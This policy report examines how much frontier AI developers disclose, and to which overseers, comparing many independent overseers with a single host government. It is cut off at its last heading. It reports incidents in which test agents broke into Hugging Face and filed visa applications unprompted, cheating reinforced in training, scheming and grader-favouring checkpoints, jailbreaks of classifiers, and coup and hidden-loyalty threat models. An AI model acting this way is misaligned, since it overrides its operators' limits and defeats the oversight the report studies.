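# Transparency of frontier AI development to multiple independent overseers

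## Who is told what about frontier AI development today

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. A few companies train them, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI and, in China, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud. These frontier developers know much that outsiders don't, such as how they trained a model, what it can do with its safeguards off, what their own staff use it for, and what has gone wrong. They publish some of this information and share some in confidence with overseers, which are bodies entitled to receive non-public information about a developer and to act or report on it. An overseer can be a government agency, an auditor, an outside evaluator or the company's own board. It is independent if neither the developer nor any other overseer decides its appointment, funding, access or findings, so a board whose members the chief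 executive picks is not independent.

For most of the field's history, developers decided for themselves how much to disclose. In 2023 several of them promised the White House that they would publish a report with every significant new model. By 2025, according to Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*, Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing any safety test results. OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and risks. That September, California's governor signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which made some of what developers had promised a legal duty. New York adopted its own law later that year, and Illinois did so in 2026.

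### Three risks

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, MINT Lab's digest of research and news, reports that OpenAI later found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model responsible, and that further training had reinforced it.

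Misuse means that people outside the developer use a model to cause serious harm, such as a cyberattack. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute had seven experts grade nine companies, reports that Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown software flaws across nearly every major operating system and browser. The model also wrote working attacks on them without human guidance, sometimes for less than $50 a run. When Anthropic released Fable 5, a successor with safeguards, to the public in June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered its suspension within days on national security grounds. The order was based on feared misuse, not on an attack that had taken place.

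An insider power grab means that company leaders or officials use privileged control of AI to take power without legitimate consent. The best available case is a scenario in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a primer by the evaluation organisation Apollo Research. In this scenario, a developer keeps its most advanced system in house and uses it for AI research. Each generation speeds up work on the next, the company pulls far ahead of everyone else, and power accumulates inside it while nobody outside notices. Stix and colleagues think this could disrupt democratic institutions, gradually or abruptly.

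A company's leaders usually want to find out about a misaligned model or a malicious customer, so they can be an overseer's best source of information. But in an insider power grab, they may be suspects themselves, and they also decide what the company discloses.

### Transparency and capability access

Transparency means giving an overseer information about development, while capability access means letting someone use a model. People often confuse the two, but either can occur without the other. In the summer of 2026, AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, ran safety test questions through Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside a secure enclave, a sealed-off region of hardware. Google could not see the questions, and AVERI could not see the model's weights (its numerical parameters). AVERI learned how the model answered, but nothing about how Google had trained it or what Google's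 staff did with it.

METR, another nonprofit evaluator, had nearly the opposite arrangement when it reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models. According to Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Anthropic shared existing internal documents and answered written and spoken questions. Someone given information might leak that information, whereas the risk with capability access is that someone might misuse the model.

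### What the public, auditors, governments and boards see

The information at stake falls into five kinds: training, capabilities, safeguards, internal deployment and incidents.

The public learns little about the computing power, data and methods used to train a model, or about its checkpoints, the copies that a developer saves during training. California requires developers to post documentation about training data, but their transparency reports under SB 53 need only cover such things as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. The largest companies must add summaries of their risk assessments. Neither California nor New York requires developers to describe their training methods.

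Auditors usually test the finished model. Apollo Research argued in July 2026 that this is not enough, because a tendency to scheme, meaning to pursue misaligned goals covertly, may appear partway through training and no longer be visible in the final checkpoint. It proposed three levels of outside access: to intermediate checkpoints, to the training data and the records of the model's attempts at training tasks, and to the history of how the developer responded to warning signs. In Apollo's own work on a training run of OpenAI's o3 model, a late checkpoint sided with the grader against the developer's preferences 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier one. This gives the proposal some support, although the figures come from a single scenario about breaking a promise. Such access is rare. When METR's reviewers spent six days on OpenAI's premises after the Hugging Face attack, the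 scope they had agreed with the company excluded how the behaviour arose in training.

Developers disclose most about what their models can do. They publish test scores in system cards, and two government bodies, the British AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test frontier models themselves. Published scores can still leave a model's level of risk unclear. *Transformer* cites an independent analyst who studied OpenAI's biological-risk tests for its o1-preview model and could not tell whether the model met the company's own definition of high risk. The analyst doubted that OpenAI could tell either. Companies also differ widely in how much they disclose. The panel behind the *AI Safety Index* graded nine companies on information sharing and gave Anthropic a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B- each, and the other six a D+ or lower.

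Safeguards are the measures that stop a model from behaving harmfully or stop people from using it harmfully. The public gets only an outline of them, partly because the details would help an attacker. Anthropic and OpenAI gave government testers at UK AISI and CAISI non-public versions of their classifiers, the filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs. The testers found several ways past them, including universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat the safeguards on almost any subject. The companies used the findings to strengthen their defences. Charnock and colleagues also report that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and discovered several new weaknesses. In each case outsiders found problems that insiders had missed, but the company had chosen to give them access.

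The public mostly learns about incidents from what the developer, the victim or the press decides to publish. SB 53 requires a developer to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition of such an incident is narrow. Theft of model weights counts only if death or injury results. A "catastrophic risk" is one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If an AI agent breaks into another company's servers, nobody gets hurt and the damage stays below that threshold, the developer must report the break-in only if the model also used deception to subvert the developer's own controls, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that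 shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Whether the Hugging Face attack meets that test is open to argument. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must also produce a yearly report on incidents, with the details aggregated and anonymised, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

A company's directors can in principle ask to see everything, but it is hard to establish what they actually see. Reviewers for the *AI Safety Index* could not determine which body inside Google DeepMind can halt a deployment without the executives' agreement. They also urged OpenAI to remove its leaders' ability to override the Safety Advisory Group, the company's internal risk committee. Under SB 53, risk summaries and incident reports go to the public and the state, but large developers must also give employees an anonymous internal channel for raising safety concerns. At least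 once a quarter, they must share those concerns and the company's responses with their officers and directors.

### Why internal deployment is the least visible stage

Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, often before or without public release. Stix and colleagues confine the term to systems available "exclusively for the developing organization". Charnock and colleagues object that this leaves out models that customers can also use, even when those models do sensitive work inside the company. They count any model that performs what they call privileged tasks, such as AI research, generating training data or evaluating other models. The wider definition suits oversight better, since selling a model to customers reveals little about how the company uses it internally.

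Customers, researchers and journalists can examine a publicly released model and report problems with it, but they cannot do this with a model used only inside the company. Stix and colleagues also point out that outsiders cannot safely infer what the internal version is like from the public one. The internal version may have fewer safeguards and wider permissions, some employees or other AI systems may have privileged access to it, and the company may use it for work that customers never see, above all developing the next model.

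Companies also have a commercial reason to keep their best AI systems in-house and say little about them. AI researchers are their scarcest and most valuable labour, and the first company to automate that work gains a lead that may reinforce itself. Stix and colleagues conclude that some of the most advanced systems may only ever be used inside the companies that built them.

Their April 2025 primer is partly forecast. They acknowledge a large information gap, and they found no public evidence either way on whether companies scrutinise internal systems less closely than released ones. Later disclosures are consistent with the primer. Anthropic said that its staff used Mythos widely during the later stages of the model's development, and that staff who used the preview version reported an average fourfold gain in productivity. In July 2026, reviewers for the *AI Safety Index* were still urging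 OpenAI to assess the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use.

Charnock and colleagues list what an outsider would need to know, including the share of the company's computing that goes to running internal models and how long those models work without human steering, whether for seconds, hours or days. The list also includes the proportion of changes to the training pipeline that a human expert reviews, whether anyone has tried to make the model fool its monitors, and roughly how many employees have access. Charnock and colleagues concede that some of these figures would reveal strategy to competitors or prompt them to speed up, so they would publish only summaries and give the sensitive numbers to regulators or trusted third parties.

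### What the law requires

The law requires much less than that. Of the three state laws, only California's is in force as of October 2026. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026 (law firm alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), and much of its wording matches California's law (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). The California and New York laws both apply to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and they place the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

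Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed on July 6, 2026, goes further than the California and New York laws by requiring an annual audit by an independent third party, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from self-reported disclosure to verification. The duty to disclose to the state begins in January 2027 and the audits begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The legislation tracker BillTrack50 also lists periodic summaries on internal use among the law's duties. Some of the deadlines below come from a fact sheet by Carahsoft, a technology reseller, and the fact sheet is weaker evidence than the statute.

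The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign it write a model report for the European Commission's AI Office. The report must describe how the developer has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models.

| Rule | What the developer hands over | Recipient | Confidentiality | Start | Source |
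|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies; incident reports within 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | Only staff with a specific need to know may see internal-use summaries; exempt from the Public Records Act | January 1, 2026 | California Legislature; AGORA |
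| New York RAISE Act | The same summary, every three months or on another schedule that the state office agrees to; incident reports within 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Only authorised staff may see internal-use summaries; exempt from the state's freedom of information law | January 1, 2027 | New York State Senate; *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* |
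| Illinois SB 315 | Periodic internal-use summaries; incident reports within 72 hours; annual independent audit | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General, for incidents and audits | Developer publishes a summary and a redacted audit report within 30 days | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 | Davis Wright Tremaine; Carahsoft; BillTrack50 |
| EU Code of Practice | Model report, including how the developer uses the model in building or checking other models | AI Office of the European Commission | Not public; the AI Act binds officials to confidentiality | August 2, 2025; Commission can enforce from August 2, 2026 | Charnock and colleagues for the contents; AI Act for the rest |

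How many people see a developer's reports depends partly on each state's rules for sharing them. In California, the Attorney General or the Office of Emergency Services may pass incident reports on to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). That clause also covers reports from whistleblowing employees, but it does not mention the quarterly summaries on internal use, which seem to reach only a few cleared officials in one office. New York's office may send both incident reports and internal-use summaries to other government bodies at its discretion.

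New York and California also differ on what happens if the federal government sets up its own reporting system. Either state may accept a federal standard in place of its incident rules. In New York, a developer that chooses to follow the federal standard must send the state a copy of every report at the same time as it files with the federal authorities. California's law has no such requirement, so the state might have to rely on the federal government to learn of an incident at a California company.

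A larger gap concerns models that developers use only internally. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 legal texts and proposals and found that "deploy" could in most cases be read to include internal use. The California and New York statutes rule out that reading because both define deploying as making a model available to a third party. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model, so it need not publish one for a model that only its own staff use. That leaves mainly the quarterly summary, and Charnock and colleagues point out that SB 53 does not specify what the summary should contain about internal deployments. The developer both carries out the assessment and writes the summary. It may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. That rule probably does more to deter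 lies than to make developers disclose facts they weren't asked for.

The Illinois audit should help somewhat with this. The auditor, who must have no financial interest in the developer, checks whether the company has complied with its own published safety framework. An auditor can only hold a company to what it has written down, and the *AI Safety Index* reviewers found that companies' frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds and clear decision-making authority. Among California's 2025 bills, SB 813 proposed that the Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI models, and AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enrol with the state.

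According to the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace*, a federal bill known as FRONTIER would override the California, New York and Illinois laws on transparency, audits and incident reporting. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill, which would require independent audits and transparency reports from large frontier developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Other channels for information depend on developers' consent: a voluntary White House accord from September 2026, contracts that admit evaluators into companies, and whatever developers choose to share with foreign governments.

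Most of the confidential information that the law requires developers to disclose therefore goes to one or two public offices in each jurisdiction, in a form the developers largely choose. Who else should be told, and what?

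## The case for many independent overseers

The fullest argument for informing several overseers comes from research on coups. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the AI strategy research institute Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that sufficiently advanced AI could let one person or a handful of people take control of a state, even an established democracy. They consider the leaders of AI developers, heads of state and senior military officers the most likely to attempt this. Because that list includes both the people who run a developer and the officials who might supervise it, the researchers don't want either group to be the only one that knows what is going on.

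### What to share, and with whom

Forethought asks developers to disclose what their AI systems can do, including systems that only their own staff use. The abilities that matter most are AI research, weapons research, hacking, strategy and persuasion. Developers should also disclose who uses the systems, for what purpose and with how much computing power. They should share each model's specification, which describes how the model should behave, and evidence of how well the model follows it. They should also describe their safeguards against coups and publish their own estimate of the risk, with sensitive parts removed.

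Forethought would ideally like all of this to be public. Where publication would threaten national security, enable misuse or expose trade secrets, it wants the full version to go to several trusted groups: a significant number of the developer's employees, officials in the executive branch, legislators from all major parties, and expert bodies such as AI safety institutes and independent auditors. It also wants academics, allied countries, civil society groups and journalists to receive the full version where possible.

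A second list adds the developer's board and officials from trusted foreign governments and international organisations. It covers who should be able to use a powerful general-purpose model if the public cannot, with the same level of access as the head of state and the company's executives. If they don't get that access, they should at least be able to see how others use the model.

Two further recommendations address dishonest disclosure. Auditors should have enough access to confirm that the disclosed information is accurate and the redactions are justified, so that officials without technical training can rely on it. Employees should have secure ways to report wrongdoing, and developers should configure AI systems to alert independent parties when someone asks for help with a coup.

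Davidson thinks most of these measures would also make it harder for AI systems to seize control themselves. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, he called such interventions "pretty generally good across both coup risk and misalignment risk". He put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10% and the chance of an AI takeover at roughly the same, though he described the number as "very made up". If the two risks are close to equal, a measure that reduces both deserves more effort than its effect on either one alone would justify.

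The two aims conflict when a government considers merging frontier development into a single project. Forethought concedes a merger could reduce racing between companies, allow more spending on safety and make models harder to steal. It still advises against one unless other risks require it, because outsiders would struggle to check a project with no equal. In the AXRP interview, Davidson said a very carefully designed single project could be safer than today's arrangements, but he expected several regulated projects to be safer still.

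### The argument in five premises

Extended from coups to all three risks, the argument runs like this:

1. Misalignment, misuse and insider power grabs all grow at a stage of development that outsiders cannot see.
2. An outsider who learns of the danger at that stage can interrupt it.
3. Any single overseer may fall under the developer's influence, miss the danger or be the wrongdoer.
4. Several independent overseers rarely fail together.
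5. Telling them costs less, in leaks and in faster racing, than it gains.

Premises 1 and 2 only give a reason to tell somebody. The case for telling more than one overseer depends on the other three.

Outsiders cannot examine a model that stays inside the company, and they may not know for months what it can do. In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo guesses that the public usually hears of a frontier capability three to nine months after it exists. He expects companies to keep quiet for longer once their systems automate research. AGI here means a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task.

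Stix and colleagues say that this stage could lead to humans losing control of AI systems that do AI research, as well as to the build-up of power in their scenario. Misuse fits this pattern less well, because victims and security researchers can see the harm itself. Only its early signs are hidden, such as what a model can do without safeguards. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) observes that most AI regulation assumes danger begins at release and requires little disclosure before then. Anyone who defends that design rejects premise 1. The attack on Hugging Face is evidence against their position, because the agents that broke in were taking a test, not serving customers.

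Knowing about a danger doesn't stop it, so Forethought treats the power to decide as a separate measure. It suggests strong independent boards, contracts that let either a company or a government veto a dangerous project, and rules that require approval before certain developments. Kokotajlo admits that even under his own, much more public scheme, "the same tiny group of biased people" would still make the decisions, and a wider range of people would only inform them.

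Disclosure might still help even if overseers have no veto. Charnock and colleagues expect developers who must describe their safety practices to follow them more closely, and to compete for a reputation as the most responsible. Forethought suggests, as a reason for hope rather than a finding, that many people would seize power only if an easy opportunity came to them, so removing easy opportunities might prevent most attempts.

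A critic can reject premise 2 by arguing that a determined leader will remove the safeguards. Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of them, but replies that the leader could not remove some without other people's consent, because a government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms of service on its own and other powerful groups would resist losing information they had come to rely on.

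**One overseer is not enough.** Kokotajlo argues that a company leader who wanted to seize power would have good reason to tell the president about the project. If the White House knew nothing, a whistleblower's story might alarm it into closing the project. If the president already believed that the project needed protection from Chinese spies, his first thought would be that the whistleblower was a traitor. He would also lack the expertise to judge the company's safety case, the structured argument that its system is safe, and he would hesitate to bring in experts because each one might leak.

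This is a scenario, but the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb, offers some support. According to the AI Futures Project, the programme hid its work from Congress, partly for fear of losing its funding, but failed to keep it secret from the Soviet Union. Anyone who would inform only the host government must either reject premise 3 for that government or believe that leaks would do more harm than a captured overseer. Similarly, companies that prefer to pick their own reviewers must believe that being chosen by the developer does not weaken a reviewer.

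**Failing separately.** Davidson's best illustration of premise 4 is two companies that train their models separately, so that each can use its own model to check the other's for hidden loyalties. If one model turns out to secretly serve an executive, that gives little reason to think the other does. Overseers may be less independent of one another. For example, a regulator, an auditor and a legislative committee that all read the same company-written summary will all miss whatever the company left out.

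Forethought responds that auditors should have access to a model's internals and training data, and ideally to the training code and the record of changes to it. That helps, but the other overseers then depend on the auditors. Forethought also warns that auditors with weaker AI than the developer may fail to detect a hidden loyalty, a weakness that could affect every auditor at once. Critics who doubt premise 4 therefore have a serious point, and each additional overseer improves detection less the more its failures overlap with those of the others.

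Differences in power may matter as much as differences in information. Because no organisation controls the whole chain from the model and its computing power to its final use, *Who Can Say No?* (2026) favours several partly independent centres that watch one another, each with a power the others lack. These could include developers and the asset managers, pension funds and sovereign wealth funds with trillions invested in frontier AI. A pension fund cannot inspect a training run, but it can question the companies it owns shares in. The paper also points out that once a developer publishes a model's weights, there is no longer a company for a supervisor to work inside, so the case for many overseers applies less to open models.

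Kokotajlo used to reject premise 5, that openness is worth its downsides. He thought openness would feed a race, and that the winner would be whoever neglected safety or used AI most aggressively against others. He now believes that rivals will race about as hard as they can whatever anyone announces. He also thinks company leaders and officials exaggerate the downsides of disclosure, because the Chinese government will very likely learn what is happening through spying, and a published safety case would do little to help it build stronger models. He expects openness to bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to checking safety cases and looking for misalignment.

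That multiplier is a guess, and the point about spies applies less to rival companies and criminal groups, which cannot spy as well as a foreign intelligence service. His change of mind also depends on the claim that news of a breakthrough does not make rivals speed up. If it does, his old objection returns. Some of his proposals would reveal more than confidential reporting would. Developers would post their best internal test scores publicly and give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to models still in internal use. Someone could accept premise 5 for a report to a few cleared officials and reject it for these proposals. Those who want a single government overseer go further and reject it for any wide group, since each additional recipient adds some risk of a leak.

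### What each risk requires an overseer to see and do

An overseer would put different questions to the same records depending on the risk:

| Information or power | Misalignment | Misuse | Insider power grab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests, including on in-house models | Could the model evade its developer's controls? | What could an attacker do with it? | Do a few insiders hold abilities that nobody else has? |
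| Model specification, and how well the model follows it | Where does behaviour depart from the developer's intentions? | Which requests should the model refuse? | Does the model put its leaders' orders above the law? |
| Training data, code and change history | Where did a harmful tendency come from? | Little use | Did someone train in a hidden loyalty? |
| Tests of safeguards | Can the model get past internal monitoring? | Can a customer get past the filters? | Can an executive obtain a version without safeguards? |
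| Compute allocation and usage logs | Is a model running without authorisation? | Little use for attacks by customers | Who instructs the models, for what purpose and on what scale? |
| Internal incidents | Has a model cheated, deceived or escaped? | Has anyone stolen or abused a model? | Has anyone bypassed security or silenced staff? |
| Power to act | Stop a training run or internal use | Delay a release or restrict access | Block leaders from acting alone; alert legislators and courts |

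Capability tests come closest to serving all three purposes. Anthropic's test results on Mythos's hacking skill were relevant to what a malicious customer might do, what a misaligned copy could do, and what advantage a few insiders would have if they alone could use the model without restrictions. Forethought includes hacking among the abilities that could help a small group take power, so the same results could be useful to a cyber agency, a technical evaluator and a legislative committee.

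The results of safeguard tests are less widely useful. A finding that no customer could get past the public filters mostly helps in assessing misuse, because it doesn't show whether an executive can have the filters switched off. METR's attack on Anthropic's internal monitoring was closer to what an overseer needs to assess misalignment. Testing for an insider threat would take a third exercise. Forethought proposes that a team try, under realistic conditions, to obtain a model without safeguards or to insert a secret loyalty, and that the defences should hold even against senior executives.

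Davidson said in the AXRP interview that monitoring large uses of computing power could catch both misalignment and coups, but overseers need to look for different things in each case. For misalignment, the worry is a model running where nobody approved it. For coups, he is more concerned with "legitimate" uses, meaning those that somebody in charge has approved. An overseer who checks only for unauthorised activity would therefore not flag a chief executive's own project if he had approved it himself.

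Records of who instructs the models, and what they ask for, are mainly useful for detecting power grabs, but they are hard to interpret. Forethought notes that some steps towards a coup look like legal activities such as lobbying, and that a pattern may emerge only over many sessions. It suggests logging activity and reviewing it alongside each user's official duties. A reviewer who saw a sample of conversations without knowing who wrote them could easily miss the pattern.

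Incident reports are easy to read, but a leader planning to seize power won't file one, so overseers would have to rely on employees and on the alerts that Forethought wants AI systems to send. California's quarterly summaries do not solve this problem, because they are so loosely defined that a developer could describe in detail a model's tendency to cheat and leave out how much computing power the company's chief executive controls.

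## The case for one government overseer, the developer's own

Someone can agree that an outsider should see inside a frontier developer and still think that telling many outsiders would risk too many leaks. The obvious choice is then the host government, that of the country where the developer has its headquarters. For most of the leading companies, this is the United States. US officials have acted on this position more than they have argued for it, so much of the case comes from executive orders and the reasons officials have given reporters.

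### What a host government can do that others cannot

A developer's own government can compel it, whereas an evaluator such as METR works on terms the company accepts, and a foreign government has little power over a company outside its own market. The US Commerce Department needed only a letter to take Anthropic's strongest models offline in June 2026. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), the June 12 letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, including its own foreign employees in the US. Anthropic said it could not screen out foreigners at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

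Governments also have staff with security clearances and networks built for classified information. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, set up classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects government systems, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Classified tests can draw on what the agency knows about real attacks, which it could hardly share with a nonprofit.

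Early access gives a government time to repair its own systems. Mythos found unknown flaws in nearly every browser, and flaws like these leave users exposed until they are patched. Under the June order, developers may give the federal government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The order also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse where agencies and companies confirm software flaws and coordinate patches. If ten organisations had the model during those 30 days, a thief could try to steal it from any of them.

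This argument is about access to a model's capabilities rather than transparency. It gives a reason to delay an ally's tests of a model that hacks well, but much less reason to withhold a report on how often the model cheated in training, because nobody can use such a report to hack anything.

A single overseer is also easier to hold responsible. If five bodies receive the same warning, each can assume that another will act and blame the others afterwards. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said in October 2026 that Americans want to know "the government is the cop on the beat", according to MeriTalk (2026). Some members of Congress use similar reasoning against state laws. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* describes a June 2026 draft by Trahan and Obernolte, the sponsors of the FRONTIER bill. The draft would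 require large developers to report critical safety incidents to the federal government and stop states from regulating how companies develop frontier models.

The US has not yet assigned responsibility that clearly. The NSA decides which models are dangerous, the Commerce Department decides which ones foreigners may use, and a White House task force with four leaders is designing the system for incident reports.

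Finally, a government can keep strategic knowledge from rivals. Every outside body that knows how far ahead American companies are, and what they plan next, is another target for foreign spies. But this benefit depends on the developers keeping their own secrets. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin says it is entirely possible that the Chinese government is stealing model weights from US companies, which would give it fuller access than the US government has. If that is happening, limiting the number of overseers protects much less than its defenders hope.

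### From a legal duty to voluntary testing

The United States once required companies training "dual-use foundation models" to tell the federal government about their training plans, security measures and safety test results. President Biden introduced the requirement in an October 2023 executive order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*. It covered large, broadly trained models that could pose a serious risk to security, for instance by helping non-experts make weapons or by evading human control through deception.

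Trump revoked Biden's order when he returned to office in January 2025. A second order that month, reproduced on the trade-law site CustomsMobile, revoked other AI policies on the grounds that they were barriers to American innovation. From then on, federal testers depended on the companies' consent.

The main testing body was CAISI, which began under Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. Congress has never formally authorised it, according to FedScoop. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that CAISI works through voluntary agreements and concentrates on national security, and argues that reviewing a model is not meaningful oversight if nothing follows from the review. CAISI receives $10 million a year from the government, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, according to the Associated Press in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).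 The Trahan and Obernolte draft would raise that to $100 million.

The June 2026 order kept cooperation voluntary and stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing. Ropes & Gray lawyers nevertheless warned in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that its review periods and lists of trusted partners could become requirements in practice. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export control law to impose a licence requirement on Anthropic. The Associated Press called this the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced models in *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026). According to Mondaq, the department had never before claimed that giving someone access to a model was an export.

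A US company had told senior officials that researchers could get past the models' safeguards and reach their full hacking abilities. Anthropic replied that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that this did not justify recalling a model with hundreds of millions of users, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*.

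On June 26 the department let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. The same day, another developer said the government had asked it to release its new models first to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with officials. The department lifted the remaining limits on Anthropic on June 30 (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

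Defenders of a single overseer can point to how fast the department acted. But the government and the company disagreed about how serious the flaw was, and a second overseer with the same evidence could have helped settle the question.

### American testers first

On September 24, 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior official told Politico the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared them with partners. "Because they're American companies," the official said, adding that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. A British official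 confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

Anthropic appeared to have complied already. It had not given UK AISI its Mythos 5.1 model, which it said was available only to a set of US organisations while it worked with the government to widen access. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, had acknowledged the lack of access in a letter to a parliamentary committee earlier that month, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. He pointed out that his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. This fits the policy the official described only if American testers had finished with Astra first, which neither side confirmed.

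The news broke in the same week that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, argued at the United Nations that UK AISI should play a leading role in AI safety. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme". The British government replied that the risks do not stop at national borders and that it was still working closely with Washington.

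The White House had asked for a delay rather than a ban, citing the patching argument. The strength of that argument depends on how much danger British testing adds. The added danger is probably small compared with that of a commercial launch, since a government institute tests a model with a limited staff and has a strong incentive to protect its access. The drawback of the delay was that a much better funded civilian tester had to wait while American agencies went first.

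On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the decision, so American developers could again give Britain early access. Reuters relayed the story in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) but had no immediate reply from the White House, OpenAI or Anthropic, so the account rests on one newspaper. Even if it is accurate, officials can withdraw an informal request without explanation and later make it again.

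### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal AI policy (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Clayton chairs it. On October 9, after Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had filed visa applications on a live State Department website, the force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and move quickly to remedy any harm (Hoefer, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, 2026).

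The demand had little law behind it. The force adopted its charter at its first formal meeting on October 15 without discussing new laws or rules, according to a White House account reported by Bloomberg and cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Its leaders had warned that week that they would not tolerate late notification. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to build a reporting system that gives the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of AI models. On October 17 Clayton said the force was considering mandatory reporting.

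On October 16, three federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents. They define a control incident as one in which AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator has set, according to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026). The definition covers near-misses and requires no deaths, injuries or minimum damage, so it would include many events that California's law leaves out. If Michael's system adopts these definitions, the federal government could learn of failures well before they cause harm.

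The force has 120 days to send the president its recommendations, which would be due in mid-February 2027 counting from its charter. Its most concrete step so far was a December 3 meeting with six companies that had signed the White House accord. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by December 31 and to aim for a meeting of an independent board committee by January 31, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). So the administration does not intend to rely on government alone, although an auditor that a developer hires and can replace is not independent of that developer.

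Incident reports show a government what has gone wrong, but not how much of their research companies have handed over to AI. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in October the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that developers disclose how they use AI to build new models, which would give the federal government a closer view of that work. The proposal would extend federal oversight to internal deployment.

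A House bill from August, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, has a similar aim. It would let CAISI ask developers for internal figures, including estimates of how much work AI does without human review. Taking part in the testing programme would remain voluntary, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI*, so a company could avoid answering by staying out. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose letting both the public and the government see more of this research, and they want to avoid creating a regulator that someone is likely to misuse.

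### What a sole overseer could do with its knowledge

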